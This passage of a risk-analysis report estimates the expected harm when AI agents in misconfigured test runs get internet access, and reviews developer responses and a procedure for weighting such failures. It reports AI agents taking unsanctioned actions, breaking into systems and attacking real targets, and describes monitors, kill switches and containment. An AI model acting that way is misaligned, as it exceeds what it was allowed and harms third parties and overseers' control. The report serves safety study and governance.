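If each misconfigured run costs €5,000 in staff time, and a serious breach costs €50 million on average, the formula becomes:

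weight = (100 × €5,000) + (100 × 0.082 × *s* × €50 million)

| Chance that an unsanctioned run ends in a serious breach (*s*) | Direct cost a year | Cost a year through breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | €500,000 | €41,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | €500,000 | €410,000 |
| 1 in 100 | €500,000 | €4.1 million |
| 1 in 10 | €500,000 | €41 million |

The two parts are equal when *s* is about 1 in 820. Replacing 8% with either end of its range would change the last column by less than a factor of two, but varying *s* across its plausible values changes it a thousandfold. Finding out how often an unsanctioned action leads to serious harm would therefore improve the estimate much more than another few hundred runs like AISI's.

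The average cost of a breach is just as uncertain. If one serious breach in 1,000 caused a €1 trillion disaster, the average would rise from €50 million to €1.05 billion, and every figure in the last column would be 21 times as large. If only one in 10 million did, the average would hardly change. We can't currently tell from any incident record which assumption is closer to the truth, and the difference between them explains much of the disagreement between people who worry about unprecedented losses and people who don't.

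### Why 8% may not apply elsewhere

The 8% is an average over seven models that behaved very differently:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Mythos 5 would be expected to take an unsanctioned action in 21 of 100 misconfigured runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in three. These figures are uncertain because agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. The runs therefore weren't independent, and the true margins of error are wider than the usual formula gives.

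AISI's conditions were also unusual. It set the agents a hacking challenge, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and gave no specific instruction against misusing the internet or deceiving people. Most customers do none of this, so *p* is probably much lower in normal use. But normal use involves far more runs. If a billion ordinary sessions a year each had a 1 in 10 million chance of an unsanctioned action, there would be about 100 such actions a year.

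There were six break-ins among the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search, a much lower rate of about 1 in 23,500. This probably underestimates *p*, because Anthropic selected runs in which Claude *could* have had internet access, and many of them may not have had it. Like Irregular's figure, it also excludes lesser actions.

The value of fixing settings depends on how often agents have internet access anyway. Suppose the same developer also gives agents access on purpose in 1,000 runs a year. At 8.2%, there would be about 90 runs with an unsanctioned action, most of them among the 1,000. This is what various changes would do:

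| Change | Runs with an unsanctioned action |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| Eliminate misconfigured runs | 82 |
| Halve the planned internet access | 49 |
| Use a model half as likely to misuse access | 45 |
| Add a monitor that blocks nine in ten | 9 |

Even perfect settings would achieve little in this case, but they would remove nearly the whole problem for a developer that almost never allows access on purpose. So general advice to give ordinary failures more weight can be right for one company and wrong for another with the same model.

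### What developers have changed

Anthropic's largest reported reassignment of staff began before the company knew about any of the break-ins. In April 2026 it started a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic described the move in a 31 August post about its response to the incidents, but Fortune (2026) also dates the start to April. Product teams paused most new features, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, which most had done by early summer.

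This was a considerable investment in ordinary operations, but Anthropic says it did not cover evaluations, especially those in other companies' test environments. The drains at Pirbright were a similar gap.

Since the incidents, Anthropic has asked outside testers of its unreleased models to confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed and that the task has a solution. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If a prompt instead says "You do not have internet access" and this is false, the model has a reason to doubt that what it finds is real. These precautions take little work compared with most alignment research.

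OpenAI's changes have cost more. In August it began monitoring more of the work in which models use tools. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

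On 28 September OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally this documentation would be a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

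The safety cases would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Ordinary failures can defeat all three, so the proposal gives such failures more attention than a test of capabilities alone would. It also includes some checks on people. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would write a report looking for flaws in the safety case's argument, and each senior reviewer could veto the run. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment.

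OpenAI's later statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), partly closes that gap. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access and shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain them.

OpenAI has also built a central system called Control Room that can stop a model within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests to frontier research models until it recovers. This is a sensible way to protect a barrier from ordinary failures. Train brakes that clamp on when they lose air pressure work on the same principle.

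All these accounts come from the companies themselves. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its work from inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes assignments that mostly concern alignment and monitoring, so it isn't clear that anyone will check how often OpenAI gets its settings wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

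The same month, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that allegation, and the number means little without a definition of an incident. Sandia's count of 1,250 nuclear weapons had the same problem.

### What the safety frameworks cover

The companies' published frameworks mostly start from the main hazard. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" threshold can't go to customers until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. A wrong setting on a less capable model wouldn't cross either threshold. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

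OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses catastrophic and systemic risks under Californian and EU law, applies to models that OpenAI has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight. That could include the Hugging Face break-in, but probably not an internal outage or an accidentally exposed file.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* groups its priorities under security, safeguards, alignment and policy. It has no separate heading for operational reliability, though an engineer could file a wrong network setting under security or safeguards.

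A framework can reasonably concentrate on catastrophes, just as a radiation scale can reasonably ignore falls, provided the developer records ordinary failures elsewhere and the people who assess catastrophic risks read that record. Otherwise, one team could treat a series of open connections as a minor maintenance problem, and the team assessing catastrophic risks could remain unaware of them.

In December OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The limits are based on capability, but a developer could hardly show that its monitoring works without examining how often people forget to turn it on.

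### A procedure for setting the weights

An assessor at an AI company could set weights in five steps.

1. **Record both causes.** The record should have separate fields for what started an event and what did the harm, or could have done it, and should list the barriers that failed and those that held. OpenAI's September case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What started it | A configuration error in network isolation |
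| What could have done harm | The model's use of the connection |
| Barrier that failed | Network isolation |
| Barrier that held | The monitor that detected the contact |
| Kind | Escalation, recorded as a near miss |
| Exposure | Comparable training runs with the same error (not public) |

Each entry also needs a date and a way to revise it, because investigators change their minds, as Anthropic did about its July incidents.

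2. **Keep separate tallies.** The four kinds of accident need their own totals, and so do faults, runs and victims. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of whether a repeated failure is one incident or many as an open problem. A company can avoid having to settle it by publishing both numbers. One fault in a test environment and seven runs that attacked real systems are both useful facts, for different people.

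3. **Count exposure.** The basic unit is the run, broken down by model, by whether internet access was really open, and by which safeguards were on. Without this, nobody can turn Anthropic's six break-ins into a reliable rate. For an outage, the better unit is hours of service or the number of people who depend on it.

4. **Report near misses.** Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries use them routinely. Companies also have to go looking for these events. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, complains that the earliest of the incidents Anthropic first disclosed went unnoticed for about three months. The attack by Claude Opus 4.6 in January didn't come to light until August. The search should include misconfigured runs in which the model behaved well, because an estimate of *p* needs them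 in the denominator. Managers shouldn't reward teams for low numbers, or the reports will dry up.

5. **Set weights by the formula.** The assessor should calculate the direct harm and the harm through releases separately for each kind of failure, then add hazards that need no ordinary failure, such as misuse or planned internet access. Both *p* and *C* should be ranges, with the reasons for them written down. If one assumption about a very large loss decides the ranking, the assessor should show the ranking with and without it. The weights need recalculating whenever the company changes the model, its permissions or its safeguards.

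The assessor should then compare how much each proposed fix would reduce the total expected harm with how much time and money it would take. A ten-minute check that a connection is closed may be worth doing first even if most of the expected harm comes from other causes.
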